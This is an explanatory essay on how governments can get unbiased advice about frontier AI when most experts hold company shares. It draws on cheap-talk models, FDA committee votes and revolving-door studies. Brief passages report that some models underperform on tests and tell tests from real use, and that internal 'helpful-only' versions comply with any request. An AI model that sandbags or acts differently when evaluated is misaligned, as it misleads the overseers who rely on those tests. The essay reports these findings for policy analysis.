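# How governments can get independent advice on frontier AI when most experts work for the companies

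## What the companies know that governments do not

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. Governments have to decide whether and how to control what these companies build, but most people who understand the models in detail work for a frontier developer, used to work for one, or own shares in one. An official who wants advice can take it from people with something to gain or lose, look for experts without such ties, or build expertise inside the government. How well each option works depends on what the official needs to know.

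Suppose a developer has finished training a new model, and a minister asks whether it is safe to release. The official who drafts the answer would need to find out, at the least:

- what the model can do in dangerous areas such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and how hard the testers tried to bring those abilities out
- whether the model behaved differently because it could tell a test from real use
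- what data the developer trained it on, and whether anyone removed dangerous material first
- how often the safeguards fail when someone sets out to defeat them
- what went wrong during training, and what the model has done since the company's own staff began using it
- who would get access to it, with which tools, and how soon

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, notes that developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, but that much of this stays undisclosed. The company therefore knows things that the government needs and cannot easily check, which economists call an information asymmetry. Companies may have good reasons for withholding information, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping a model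 secure, but secrecy can also hide bad practice, such as using copyrighted material without a licence. It also makes safety harder to judge. Researchers have shown that filtering the training data can keep knowledge about biological threats out of a model, so an official who cannot find out what the data contained lacks useful evidence about what the model might produce.

### Skill, experience and company facts

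The official's list calls for three kinds of knowledge, and a government gets hold of each in a different way.

General machine-learning skill is the ability to read a technical paper, follow how developers train a model, and notice when a test does not measure what its designers claim. Universities teach it, and a government can hire graduates or train its own staff. This skill is enough for a fair amount of the work. Bengio and colleagues describe weaknesses in published tests that a competent outsider can find without company help, such as multiple-choice questions that models answer through shortcuts. They also cite a study of models fine-tuned to sound warm and empathetic. Those models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

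People gain frontier experience by training and testing the largest models themselves. They learn how a big training run goes wrong, which results to distrust, and how much more a model can do after skilled people have spent weeks on its prompts and tools. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans drew a related distinction between interactional expertise, which is enough to talk credibly with practitioners, and contributory expertise, which is enough to do the work. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies this distinction to AI and argues that AI governance now relies on interactional expertise, which starts to become inadequate as systems grow more opaque. A government can hire people with frontier experience, but teaching it is much harder because learners must practise on equipment that few organisations outside the industry can afford. Outsiders can practise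 on models whose trained parameters anyone can download, but this does not give them experience of building the most advanced systems.

Company facts are the confidential details of one firm's unreleased models, plans and incidents. University courses do not teach them. A recruit who has just left a developer will remember some, but they go out of date, and a contract may forbid her to repeat them. The government depends on the company to disclose current facts, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

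Governments have the most trouble getting facts about models that companies have not released. Once a model is on sale, users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a model used only inside the company produces no such information. Outsiders cannot reliably establish that it exists or what it does. Yet companies often run these internal models with fewer restrictions, including "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may let them write code or launch training runs. According to Bengio and colleagues, the leading companies' internal systems are also more capable than the ones they sell.

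Experience of frontier AI work and access to company information are more useful together. Someone who has run a developer's safety tests knows which records they produce, and can tell an official what to ask for and whether the reply is complete. Without that help, the official faces a circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, in which oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises a similar difficulty from economics, observing that drug inspectors can enter factories and tax authorities can demand accounts because lawmakers first decided what firms must do, and hence what the state may inspect. Governments have yet to work out whether and how to regulate AI. The paper also warns that AI firms may be able to manipulate the information they do share, much as banks tend to game financial regulators' stress tests.

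Nobody, inside the company or outside it, can answer part of the minister's question. Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot always predict what a new model will do and cannot give robust, quantified assurances that it will avoid a particular harm. In experiments, some models have underperformed on tests, and it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* goes further, arguing that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges but no redesign of a regulator will produce an equivalent count for a model's capabilities. That may prove too pessimistic, since methods for examining models are still developing. For now, though, even a company that disclosed everything would have to fill the gaps with judgement. An adviser's interests can most easily influence the advice at those points, because an outsider has little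 to check the judgement against.

### Where the experts and the computers are

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives the best-known count of who builds advanced models. It uses a list of "notable" models that the research organisation Epoch AI selects by hand, so the figures show a general pattern rather than a complete count. Of the 95 notable models in 2025, industry produced 87 (91.6%), academia produced one, and collaborations between the two produced five. OpenAI alone released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11.

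Outsiders can also learn less from finished models than they once could. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size, amount of training data or training time for several of their most resource-intensive models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they disclose, has fallen from 58 to 40, according to a Fudan University commentary on the AI Index.

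Industry's lead is smaller in hiring new PhDs than in producing models. In the United States and Canada, 62.75% of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2024 and 31.59% to academia, according to Stanford HAI. Government took 1.96%, or about nine people. Industry's share has fallen from about 77% in 2022. It hired nearly the same number in both years (280, then 288), while the total rose by 22%, and Stanford HAI notes that all of the growth went to academia. This growth helps governments looking for general machine-learning skill, but it adds less to the supply of frontier experience, because a new professor's laboratory cannot train a frontier model.

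The cost of computing explains why. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, a rate that would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. Anthropic alone has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Much of that capacity will presumably serve customers rather than research. Even so, the sum due in one year is about 7,000 times the annual budget of the US government's AI testing centre, CAISSI (called CAISI until autumn 2026), which is $10 million according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its British counterpart,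 the AI Security Institute (AISI), has £66 million a year and priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion.

AI companies also pay far more than governments. OpenAI's stock-based pay averages $1.5 million per employee across a staff of about 4,000, as Fore (2026) reports in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. CAISSI's whole budget would cover the average stock-based pay of six or seven of those employees. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, cites a finding of "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise" and attributes it to uncompetitive pay. A few very large awards could be raising OpenAI's average, so its typical employee may get much less than $1.5 million, but the gap with a civil-service salary would still be wide.

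### Why pay in shares matters

A high salary gives an employee a reason to keep the job. Shares also tie the employee's savings to the company's future profits, and so to any rule that might change those profits.

Developers mostly grant shares in two forms. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, so it gains value as the market price rises above that price. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share once the employee meets certain conditions, usually a period of service. Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion on 30 June 2026, based on the company's own estimate of its share value at the time, and holders could already use options accounting for about half of that value. These figures come from the company's stock-market filing, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.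 Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, so an even split would give each about $18.5 million. The filing does not show how the options are distributed, but early staff surely hold far more than recent recruits.

The average option lets its holder buy an Anthropic share for $2.89, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83. An employee with 100,000 such options would have held a gain of about $8 million before tax at that price. If she advised the government to require a long round of outside testing before each release, and the resulting rule lowered the share price by 5%, she would lose $415,000. This does not show that she would slant her advice, and some rules could raise the share price, for example by burdening smaller rivals more heavily. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support.

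Former staff can keep their shares after they leave a company, and they cannot always sell them at once. The Tech Portal reports that most of Anthropic's existing holders must wait up to 180 days after the listing to sell, although employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. So someone who left Anthropic for a government post in the winter of 2026 might well arrive with most of her shares unsold. Anthropic has tried to keep some oversight of the company separate from the share price. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust of "financially disinterested trustees" with the power to elect a majority of the board.

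Critics of such ties worry about regulatory capture and the revolving door. Regulatory capture happens when public decisions are steered, by anything from bribery to shared assumptions, towards the regulated industry's interest and away from the public's. *Law Proofing the Future* summarises the economist George Stigler's reason to expect it: an industry has a concentrated stake in the rules and so engages with them, while the cost to the public is spread so thinly that few people do. Capture can happen without corruption. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, whom the paper also cites, surveyed work on a subtler mechanism, in which firms offer regulators real expertise mixed with self-interest. The revolving door is the movement of people between government posts and the industry those posts oversee. It can bring both frontier experience and the industry's assumptions into government. AISI's chief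 technology officer, for instance, previously led the governance team at OpenAI and also advises the British prime minister on AI.

### What "regulated" means in the EU, the US and the UK

The law determines what information a government can demand from companies and what it must persuade them and their staff to share. In the European Union, frontier developers have binding duties under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which took effect on 2 August 2025. A code of practice spells out what the companies that sign it must do. As Kwon and Casper read these rules in January 2026, a developer must submit a detailed report when it puts a model with systemic risk on the market and report serious incidents throughout the model's life. For a model that stays inside the company, the main document is a much more general safety framework. The developer also decides for itself whether a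 later change to a model is large enough to require a new assessment.

In the United States, some state laws require AI developers to report risks, while the federal government relies mostly on companies' promises. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use and to report incidents within 15 days. It also protects certain employee whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar but sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents and creates a register of developers. Kwon and Casper note that both laws require summaries rather than the underlying test data, and that neither provides for independent verification. A federal bill from 2025 would let officials request code, data and the models themselves, but its enforcement provisions apply only once a company releases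 a system externally. In September 2026 President Trump instead asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. The Associated Press reports that his administration has not said how it will monitor the result, and that companies can limit the access of the outside evaluators they invite or dispense with their evaluations.

Britain has no statute written for frontier models. AISI, a research organisation inside a ministry, has permission to test models before their public release. It describes its relations with the developers as "close collaborations", but it is not a regulator and cannot block a release. In debates about capture in Britain or Washington, the decision at stake is therefore often whether to have binding rules at all. Officials have to make that decision using whatever the companies have agreed to show them.

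## How much can be learned from an adviser with a stake in the answer

Officials can check some of what a company tells them about its model, such as a test result they can reproduce. They have to take much of the rest on trust, including an expert's overall judgement of how safe the model is. Economists call such advice cheap talk, meaning that the adviser gives up nothing by offering it and the listener can't verify it. A listener who knows what the adviser wants can still learn something from it, and a simple economic model gives a fairly exact idea of how much.

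### What survives when nobody can check the advice

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an adviser who knows the facts and a decision-maker who does not. The adviser sends one message, and the decision-maker then acts. Suppose the adviser owns shares in an AI company and knows how safe its new model is, on a scale from 0 (too dangerous for anyone outside the company to use) to 1 (safe for unrestricted release). The government knows only that every point on the scale is equally likely. It chooses how much access to allow, also from 0 to 1, and wants access to match safety. Its loss is the square of the gap between them, so an error of 0.2 is four times as bad as an error of 0.1.

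The adviser's loss has the same form, except that she wants the government to act as if the model were safer by b, her bias. If b is 0.05 and the model's safety is 0.5, she wants an access level of 0.55.

If the government believed her, she would say "0.55". An official who knows her bias could subtract 0.05, but she would expect that and say "0.6", and the official would then have to subtract more. No exact figure can therefore be credible, but a vague statement can, because the next vague statement up would push the government further than she wants. Sobel and Crawford proved that in every equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone, the adviser in effect divides the scale into bands and reports only which one contains the truth. With these losses, the government then sets access at the middle of that band.

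Each cut point is the value of the truth at which the adviser is indifferent between the two neighbouring reports. The access she wants there (the cut point plus b) must therefore be halfway between the levels of access that the two reports would produce. This makes each band 4b wider than the one below it. For b = 0.05, the widths go up in steps of 0.2. Three bands fit on the scale, with widths of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533 and cut points near 0.133 and 0.467. Four would not fit, since even if the lowest band had no width, the other three would need 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2.

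We can call the three reports "dangerous", "doubtful" and "safe". "Dangerous" places the model within a narrow band at the bottom of the scale, while "safe" covers more than half of it. An official should therefore learn more from a shareholder's warning than from her reassurance. The advice is still well worth having. Without it, the government would always choose 0.5 and have an expected loss of 0.083 (one twelfth), but with it the expected loss falls to about 0.016.

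The value of the advice drops quickly as the bias grows. At b = 0.2, only two reports remain, with the cut at 0.1, so the adviser admits to danger only for the worst tenth of models. The government's expected loss is then about 0.061. At b = 0.25 or more, the adviser gives the same report whatever she knows, so the government learns nothing.

In this model the government knows the adviser's bias exactly, and the information is lost anyway. A register of interests would help a real official guess how far to discount what an adviser says. But declaring her shares gives the adviser no reason to be more precise, because she still owns them.

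In theory, a neutral mediator can recover some of the loss. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) uses the same uniform scale and squared losses, but adds a mediator who hears the adviser in private and makes a partly random recommendation. The randomness weakens the link between what she says and what the government does, so she gains less by exaggerating. At b = 0.25, the best such scheme cuts the expected loss from 0.083 to 0.0625. At b = 0.05 the improvement is tiny, and two rounds of direct conversation achieve just as much. A ministry seems unlikely to pay a body to randomise its advice, but the result shows that b = 0.25 is the limit for a single report, not for every form of communication.

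### Letting the company decide

The government could also let the expert decide. She would set access at her own preferred level, which is always b too high for the government, so its loss would be b squared. At b = 0.05 that is 0.0025, about a sixth of the loss from asking for advice. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that delegating beats asking unless the conflict of interest is large compared with the decision-maker's uncertainty. An expert who makes the decision uses everything she knows, while one who only advises reports a coarse range. In the worked example, delegation beats asking at every bias for which a single report conveys any information, and it beats deciding without advice until b reaches about 0.29.

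This is a serious argument for self-regulation, and limiting the company's freedom makes it stronger. Goltsman and colleagues show that the best binding rule lets the expert choose freely up to a ceiling of 1 − b. Since she always wants too much access, the ceiling prevents her worst overshooting but still lets her use her knowledge below it. The government's expected losses are as follows.

| Bias (b) | No advice | One uncheckable report | Company decides | Company decides below a ceiling |
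|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| 0.40 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

The government has to set the ceiling before the company chooses. Dessein found that keeping a veto over the expert's choice usually makes the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An expert who faces a veto has a reason to tailor her proposal to what will be approved. The voluntary pact that American companies signed in September 2026 comes close to delegation without a ceiling.

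With a bias of 0.4, the government loses almost twice as much by delegating the decision as by deciding in ignorance. A frontier developer's bias could well be large, because it includes every harm that the company does not have to pay for. If a released model helped someone carry out a large cyberattack, the developer might lose customers and face lawsuits, but its shareholders could not lose more than the company is worth, and other people would bear the rest. So the bias is likely to be greatest for the most destructive risks, where the government has most reason to worry about getting the decision wrong.

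Squared losses also treat too much access and too little as equally bad. If too much access instead did the public nine times as much harm as an equal shortfall, a government that knew nothing would do best to set access at 0.25, and this would beat unrestricted self-regulation whenever b exceeded about 0.14. At a ratio of 100 to 1, that threshold for b drops to about 0.05. The case for delegation therefore depends heavily on what can go wrong, and it looks much stronger for a model that might give rude answers than for one that might help to make a pathogen.

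Some decisions are also closer to yes or no than to a sliding scale. Suppose models' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The government wants to release any model that scores above 0.5, and an adviser with a bias of 0.2 wants to release any that scores above 0.3. She recommends release for everything above 0.3. Those models average 0.65, so a government with no other information follows her recommendation, and the fifth of all models that score between 0.3 and 0.5 are released when they should not be. The outcome is the same as if she had made the decision herself. *Accept or Reject*, by Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, finds more generally that when an uninformed decision-maker faces a choice of this kind, advice and delegation lead to the same outcome, and a more biased adviser gets more bad projects accepted. A minister with nothing to go on except the company's word therefore gains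 very little from having the final say over a release.

### Evidence that an adviser can withhold but not fake

Advice becomes much more useful when the adviser can back it with something checkable. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Suppose every company has a test result that officials could confirm, and wants its model to look as safe as possible. The company with the best result shows it. The government now thinks worse of the companies that stayed silent, so the one with the next best result gains by showing its own, and so on until only the company with the worst result has anything to hide, and the government can infer a bad result from silence.

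To learn from an adviser with a stake in the answer, a decision-maker has to draw the right conclusion from what the adviser leaves out. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a decision-maker may be able to learn everything from a single interested party if they are strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the party's preferences. If they are neither, competition between interested parties is not generally enough to make up for it.

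A frontier developer's silence is harder to interpret, because officials often do not know which tests it has run. Suppose only half of all companies have a result, and outsiders cannot tell which half. A company with a poor result can then pass for one that never ran the test. On the same uniform scale, every company with a result below about 0.41 does better by keeping quiet, so the government never sees about two-fifths of the results.

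A rule that names the tests each developer must run and report would fix much of this, since officials could again treat a missing result as a bad sign. They would still need a way to confirm the results, such as independent testing. Even then, disclosure would cover only what tests can measure, and officials would be unable to verify the judgements that fill the gaps.

### Ten shareholders are not ten opinions

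An official who distrusts one adviser will naturally ask another. In *A model of expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan study a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn, both of whom know the truth. Consulting both always helps if the experts have opposite biases, but never helps if they are biased in the same direction, because the second expert then has no interest in correcting an exaggeration that suits her too.

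Real experts do not all know the same things, so consulting more of them helps with honest mistakes. Suppose each adviser's estimate of a model's safety is too high by 0.2 because of her shares, and is also off by a random error that is typically another 0.2 in either direction. An official who relies on one adviser's estimate has an expected squared error of 0.08. Averaging ten advisers' estimates reduces it to 0.044, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.0404. It can never fall below 0.04, because averaging cancels the random errors but leaves the shared bias. The hundred advisers will also agree quite closely, which an official could easily mistake for confirmation.

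Suppose a government recruits ten advisers from five frontier developers to advise on whether the law should require outside testing before every release. They hold shares in different companies, but if investors expect the rule to cut profits across the industry, all ten stand to lose money. Gentzkow and Kamenica, restating a condition from Milgrom and Roberts, write that when advisers present checkable evidence, the whole truth can come out if, whatever it is, at least one of them wants it known. If the truth is that the industry needs an expensive rule, none of the ten has a financial reason to want it known. An eleventh shareholder would have the same incentive, so the government might learn much more by adding one competent person who holds no shares.

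The same ten people would be more useful if the government asked whether one company's safeguards work, because the staff of its four rivals would have a reason to point out the flaws. They might exaggerate them, and the company's own staff would then have a reason to respond. The value of a group of advisers therefore depends on the question as well as the members, and a group drawn from competing companies is least useful when the question is whether to regulate them all.

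More advisers can even mean less evidence. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show that when advisers lose something by disclosing evidence, each may disclose less because others are also disclosing, and the decision-maker can end up worse off with more of them. When advisers instead lose something by hiding or falsifying evidence, under some conditions each one's openness encourages the others. Former employees who fear a lawsuit stand to lose by disclosing, and might well leave it to someone else to speak.

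Advisers with opposing biases do better. Krishna and Morgan show that experts with opposite biases can bring out the whole truth if they debate for long enough and can rebut each other, but not if two experts each speak only once. Similarly, Milgrom and Roberts find that when evidence can be checked and the parties' interests conflict sharply enough, even an unsophisticated decision-maker can do well. In AI, it is hard to find an opponent who knows as much as the company. Krishna and Morgan assume that the experts are equally well informed, but a campaigner for strict rules may have the right bias and no idea what happened in the company's training run.

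Governments could pay advisers to argue opposing sides. In *Advocates*, Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole (1999) explain why it may be better to hire two partisans than one neutral investigator. They assume that the employer cannot see how hard anyone works and can base rewards only on the resulting decision. Suppose an investigator can look for evidence that a model's existing limits can safely be lifted and for evidence that they should be tightened, and each search has a 60% chance of success. If she finds both kinds of evidence, they cancel out and the limits stay as they are, just as if she had found nothing.

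The employer cannot tell whether the adviser searched both sides and found evidence that cancelled out or didn't search at all, so it pays her only when the limits change. She has a 60% chance of being paid if she searches one side, but only 48% if she searches both, because the second search may cancel out what the first one found. No bonus, however large, will make her search both. If the employer instead hires one person to search each side and pays each of them when the decision goes their way, both have a reason to search.

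Advocates will hide whatever hurts their side, and the arrangement relies on the opponent to find it. The companies already pay people to argue for release, so a government that wanted this kind of contest would have to fund the other side and give it enough access to the model to find anything. Otherwise the official would hear a well-prepared case for the company and a speculative one against it.

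### How far real advice fits the models

People in experiments are more forthcoming than theory predicts, up to a point. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, paired "workers", who knew which of four situations they were in, with "managers", who did not. In three situations, the same project was best for both. In the fourth, the manager's best project paid the manager 120 points and the worker 10, the worker's best project paid the reverse, and a compromise paid 80 each. The researchers varied how often the fourth situation came up, from 25% to 60% of the time.

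At 60%, messages were quite informative, although the standard prediction is that they convey nothing. They scored 0.67 on a measure from 0 (no link between message and truth) to 1. Workers mostly told the truth when their interests matched the manager's, but almost always misled the manager when interests clashed. Only 2% to 12% of workers in a conflict admitted the situation or declined to comment, depending on how common conflict was. Managers who could delegate behaved much as the theory recommends. Two-thirds gave workers a free choice when conflict was rare, and only about one in seven did so when it was more common. That caution was reasonable, because workers who had a free choice in a conflict took the project that hurt the manager at least three-quarters of the time.

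Participants in the second wave of sessions earned about €26 on average, so the experiment cannot show what someone with $8 million in options would do. It does show why an adviser's general honesty can mislead. If an employee has been accurate and helpful on dozens of technical points where the company had nothing to lose, that record doesn't show how they would answer when the company's interests are at stake.

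Reputation has the same weakness. An adviser who hopes for more work has a reason not to get caught misleading anyone, and a developer that sees the same officials every few months has a stronger one. But this only works if officials can find out later that the advice was wrong. If an adviser calls a model safe and nothing bad happens in the first year, she may have been right or just lucky. The future work must also be worth more to her than the present decision. The employee who stood to lose $415,000 from a 5% fall in the share price would probably not accept that loss to protect a modest consultancy fee. Biased and unbiased advisers will both be accurate while little is at stake, so a good record is much better evidence of competence than of whether an adviser would stay honest in a big decision.

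Penalties for lying can also make an adviser's statements more informative. Kartik (2004), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, points out that people usually communicate through several channels, and that misreporting has worse consequences in some than in others. A company's signed filing, for example, carries risks that a phone call does not. According to Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, Kartik's later work shows that such consequences can improve communication and make it more attractive compared with delegation. His 2004 model also implies that a token penalty achieves little, because as the penalty shrinks, communication becomes almost the same as cheap talk, where lying has no penalty at all. A fine that a frontier developer would hardly notice would therefore do little to make its statements more reliable as evidence.

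Crawford and Sobel's adviser already knows the answer, but no one fully knows how a new frontier model will behave, and finding out more takes work. That changes some of the conclusions. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, lets the adviser decide how much effort to put into gathering information, and finds that higher recommendations can then be more precise. So the rule that "safe" is the vaguest report may not hold for a company that has to investigate first. The advantage of delegation can also disappear. In Deimen and Szalay's (2017) model, an expert who will make the decision learns only what serves her own purposes, while one who has to persuade somebody else may gather information useful to both. A developer that needs a government's agreement might therefore run tests it would skip if it could decide alone.

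The official may also know something about the subject already, which mostly helps, because she can then interpret silence and ask for the right evidence. But *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that an expert may say less when the decision-maker has information of her own. That information still counts directly towards the decision, so this is hardly a reason to stay ignorant, but a government whose staff learn more cannot assume that the company will keep telling it as much as before.

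The least realistic assumption is probably that the government knows b. Most of the results above depend on b, including where best to set the ceiling and whether to ask or delegate. Nobody has measured b for people who hold shares in AI companies, and it can't be derived from theory. The nearest evidence comes from how people with money at stake have advised on drugs and other products that governments have regulated for much longer.

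## What financial ties did to advice in other regulated industries

Committees of outside experts, many of them academics, advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs. They hear from the company that wants approval, known as the sponsor, and then vote. The FDA does not have to follow the vote. Members declare their financial ties beforehand, and transcripts show how they voted, so researchers can compare the votes of members with and without ties.

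### Votes on new drugs

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. The odds of voting in the sponsor's favour were 1.49 times as high for members with financial ties only to the sponsor as for members without ties. If 60% of members without ties backed a drug, about 69% of those with ties only to its sponsor would back it. Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had almost five times the odds of members without ties, which corresponds to 88% support in the same example.

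FDA advisory committee members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like members with no ties. The journal's press release, *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (Milbank Memorial Fund, 2014), adds that members who owned shares only in the sponsor tended to vote more favourably, while those who took speaking or similar fees from both the sponsor and its competitors tended to vote less favourably. Experts whom the whole industry wants to consult may have little reason to please any one firm.

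The study cannot show that money changed anyone's vote. Companies presumably pick doctors for their advisory boards who already think well of their products, and those doctors might have voted the same way unpaid. But the FDA kept people with the largest investments off its committees, so the data may understate the effect of a large investment.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006), an earlier and smaller study, found a weaker and odder pattern in meetings from 2001 to 2004. Members with any relevant industry tie were 10% more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug. Members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely, even though approval would presumably help a rival. Ties to the sponsor had no clear effect, but only 11 meetings had usable votes on that point. Lurie and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have screened out the strongest sponsor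 ties, or that a tie to any drug company may indicate general sympathy with the industry.

Lurie and colleagues also recounted the votes without the members who had financial ties. Excluding them made the result less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but changed no decisions. The figure of 31 may overstate the effect, because many votes were unanimously in favour, and removing anybody from a unanimous vote shrinks the margin.

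Members with financial ties can decide a closer vote. Lurie and colleagues describe a 2005 meeting, outside their sample, on the risks of three painkillers. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, while members without such ties cast 56%. Without the paid consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

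*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand) reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on whether financial ties affect members' votes. The most plausible reading is that members with a tie to one company are moderately more likely to vote in its favour. This will rarely matter when a committee is nearly unanimous, but it can decide the outcome when the committee is split.

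### Leniency or a show of skill

Unlike FDA advisers who already have financial ties when they vote, a civil servant may have none yet but hope to work for the industry she oversees. Economists have two rival theories of how that hope affects officials. One is that they go easy on possible employers to win their favour. The other is that employers want people who know the rules and can win cases, which gives ambitious officials a reason to be visibly tough.

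US patent examiners who leave the patent office mostly join law firms that file applications for inventors. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the examiners' later jobs. Those who joined law firms had granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firm that later hired them than to other firms. The gap was still 8.5 percentage points when the researchers compared each examiner's decisions across firms and allowed for each firm's usual success rate.

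An examiner might simply admire a firm's work, and so both approve its applications and want to join it. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked for signs that the hope of a job mattered:

- The examiners were also more generous to other firms in the ZIP code where they later found work, which they probably saw as possible employers.
- The gap in favour of the future employer averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong private-sector job growth and 7.4 points in weak years.
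- Examiners who later left favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the agency did not.

Patent examiners seem to have granted weaker patents to their future employers. Later patents cited these 21% to 27% less often, although citations are only a rough measure of quality. Yet the patents that the same examiners granted to other firms received 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents, so a manager who looked at their work as a whole would have seen good examiners. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite a similar finding about credit-rating analysts, who were more accurate than their colleagues overall but gave slightly higher ratings to firms they later joined.

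The study's main weakness is that it cannot show intent. An examiner may avoid annoying a firm she hopes will hire her, even if no one has offered her a job. The data also cannot show whether banning such moves would help. The prospect of a better-paid career may attract able examiners and make them work harder, so Tabakovic and Wollmann do not go as far as recommending cooling-off periods.

The second account better fits lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 of these lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts. It measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether they charged the chief executive personally.

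About 31% of the SEC lawyers left for private law firms. In cases with monetary damages, they had won more than their colleagues. Their cases were about as likely as their colleagues' to lead to criminal proceedings or include a charge against the chief executive. Those who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher on all three measures. Compared with lawyers who went to a firm with a middling degree of specialisation, those who went to one at the 75th percentile had won 28% more in damages. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to lead to criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include a charge against the chief executive.

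However, on some measures, enforcement was weaker when SEC lawyers worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or later joined firms with many former SEC staff.

The study also covers only what happens after the SEC files a case. The agency does not release data on people it investigated but did not charge, so the study could not directly detect a lawyer doing a favour by dropping a case. deHaan and colleagues checked for this indirectly by looking at cases with heavy press coverage, which would be hard to drop, and found no sign of favours there. A watchdog investigator quoted in the New York Times article *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC* was not fully reassured. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation.

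The evidence on bank supervisors is less direct. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses 34,064 online CVs of people who had worked for US banking regulators. More supervisors left for the private sector when enforcement was severe, the opposite of what we would expect if they traded leniency for jobs. The researchers suggest that experience of complex rules makes a supervisor more valuable to banks. But they compared job moves with enforcement across whole states and years, so they could not see how the people who moved had treated any bank. Banks under pressure may want to hire former supervisors whether they were strict or not.

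Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that measures of a financial firm's risk fell in the quarter after it hired a former regulator, especially if the recruit came from an agency that directly monitors such risk. The hiring firm's shares also beat its industry by an average of 0.6% on the day of the announcement. The fall in risk suggests that firms hired former regulators for their skill. But a firm that had already decided to be more careful might hire a former regulator as part of that plan, and investors could welcome useful contacts as much as expertise. The study does not establish how the recruits behaved while they were still in government.

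On balance, the bank studies support the second account, but the patent and SEC studies are better tests because they measure officials' own decisions. The patent and SEC results probably differ because the employers want different things. A patent law firm wants its clients' applications to succeed, and it deals directly with an examiner whom supervisors barely check. A firm that defends companies against the SEC earns fees from the case, does not pay the damages if its client loses, and can see how a possible recruit performs. Officials who want these jobs may therefore be lenient when toughness would hurt a future employer, and tough when it shows a skill that the employer can sell.

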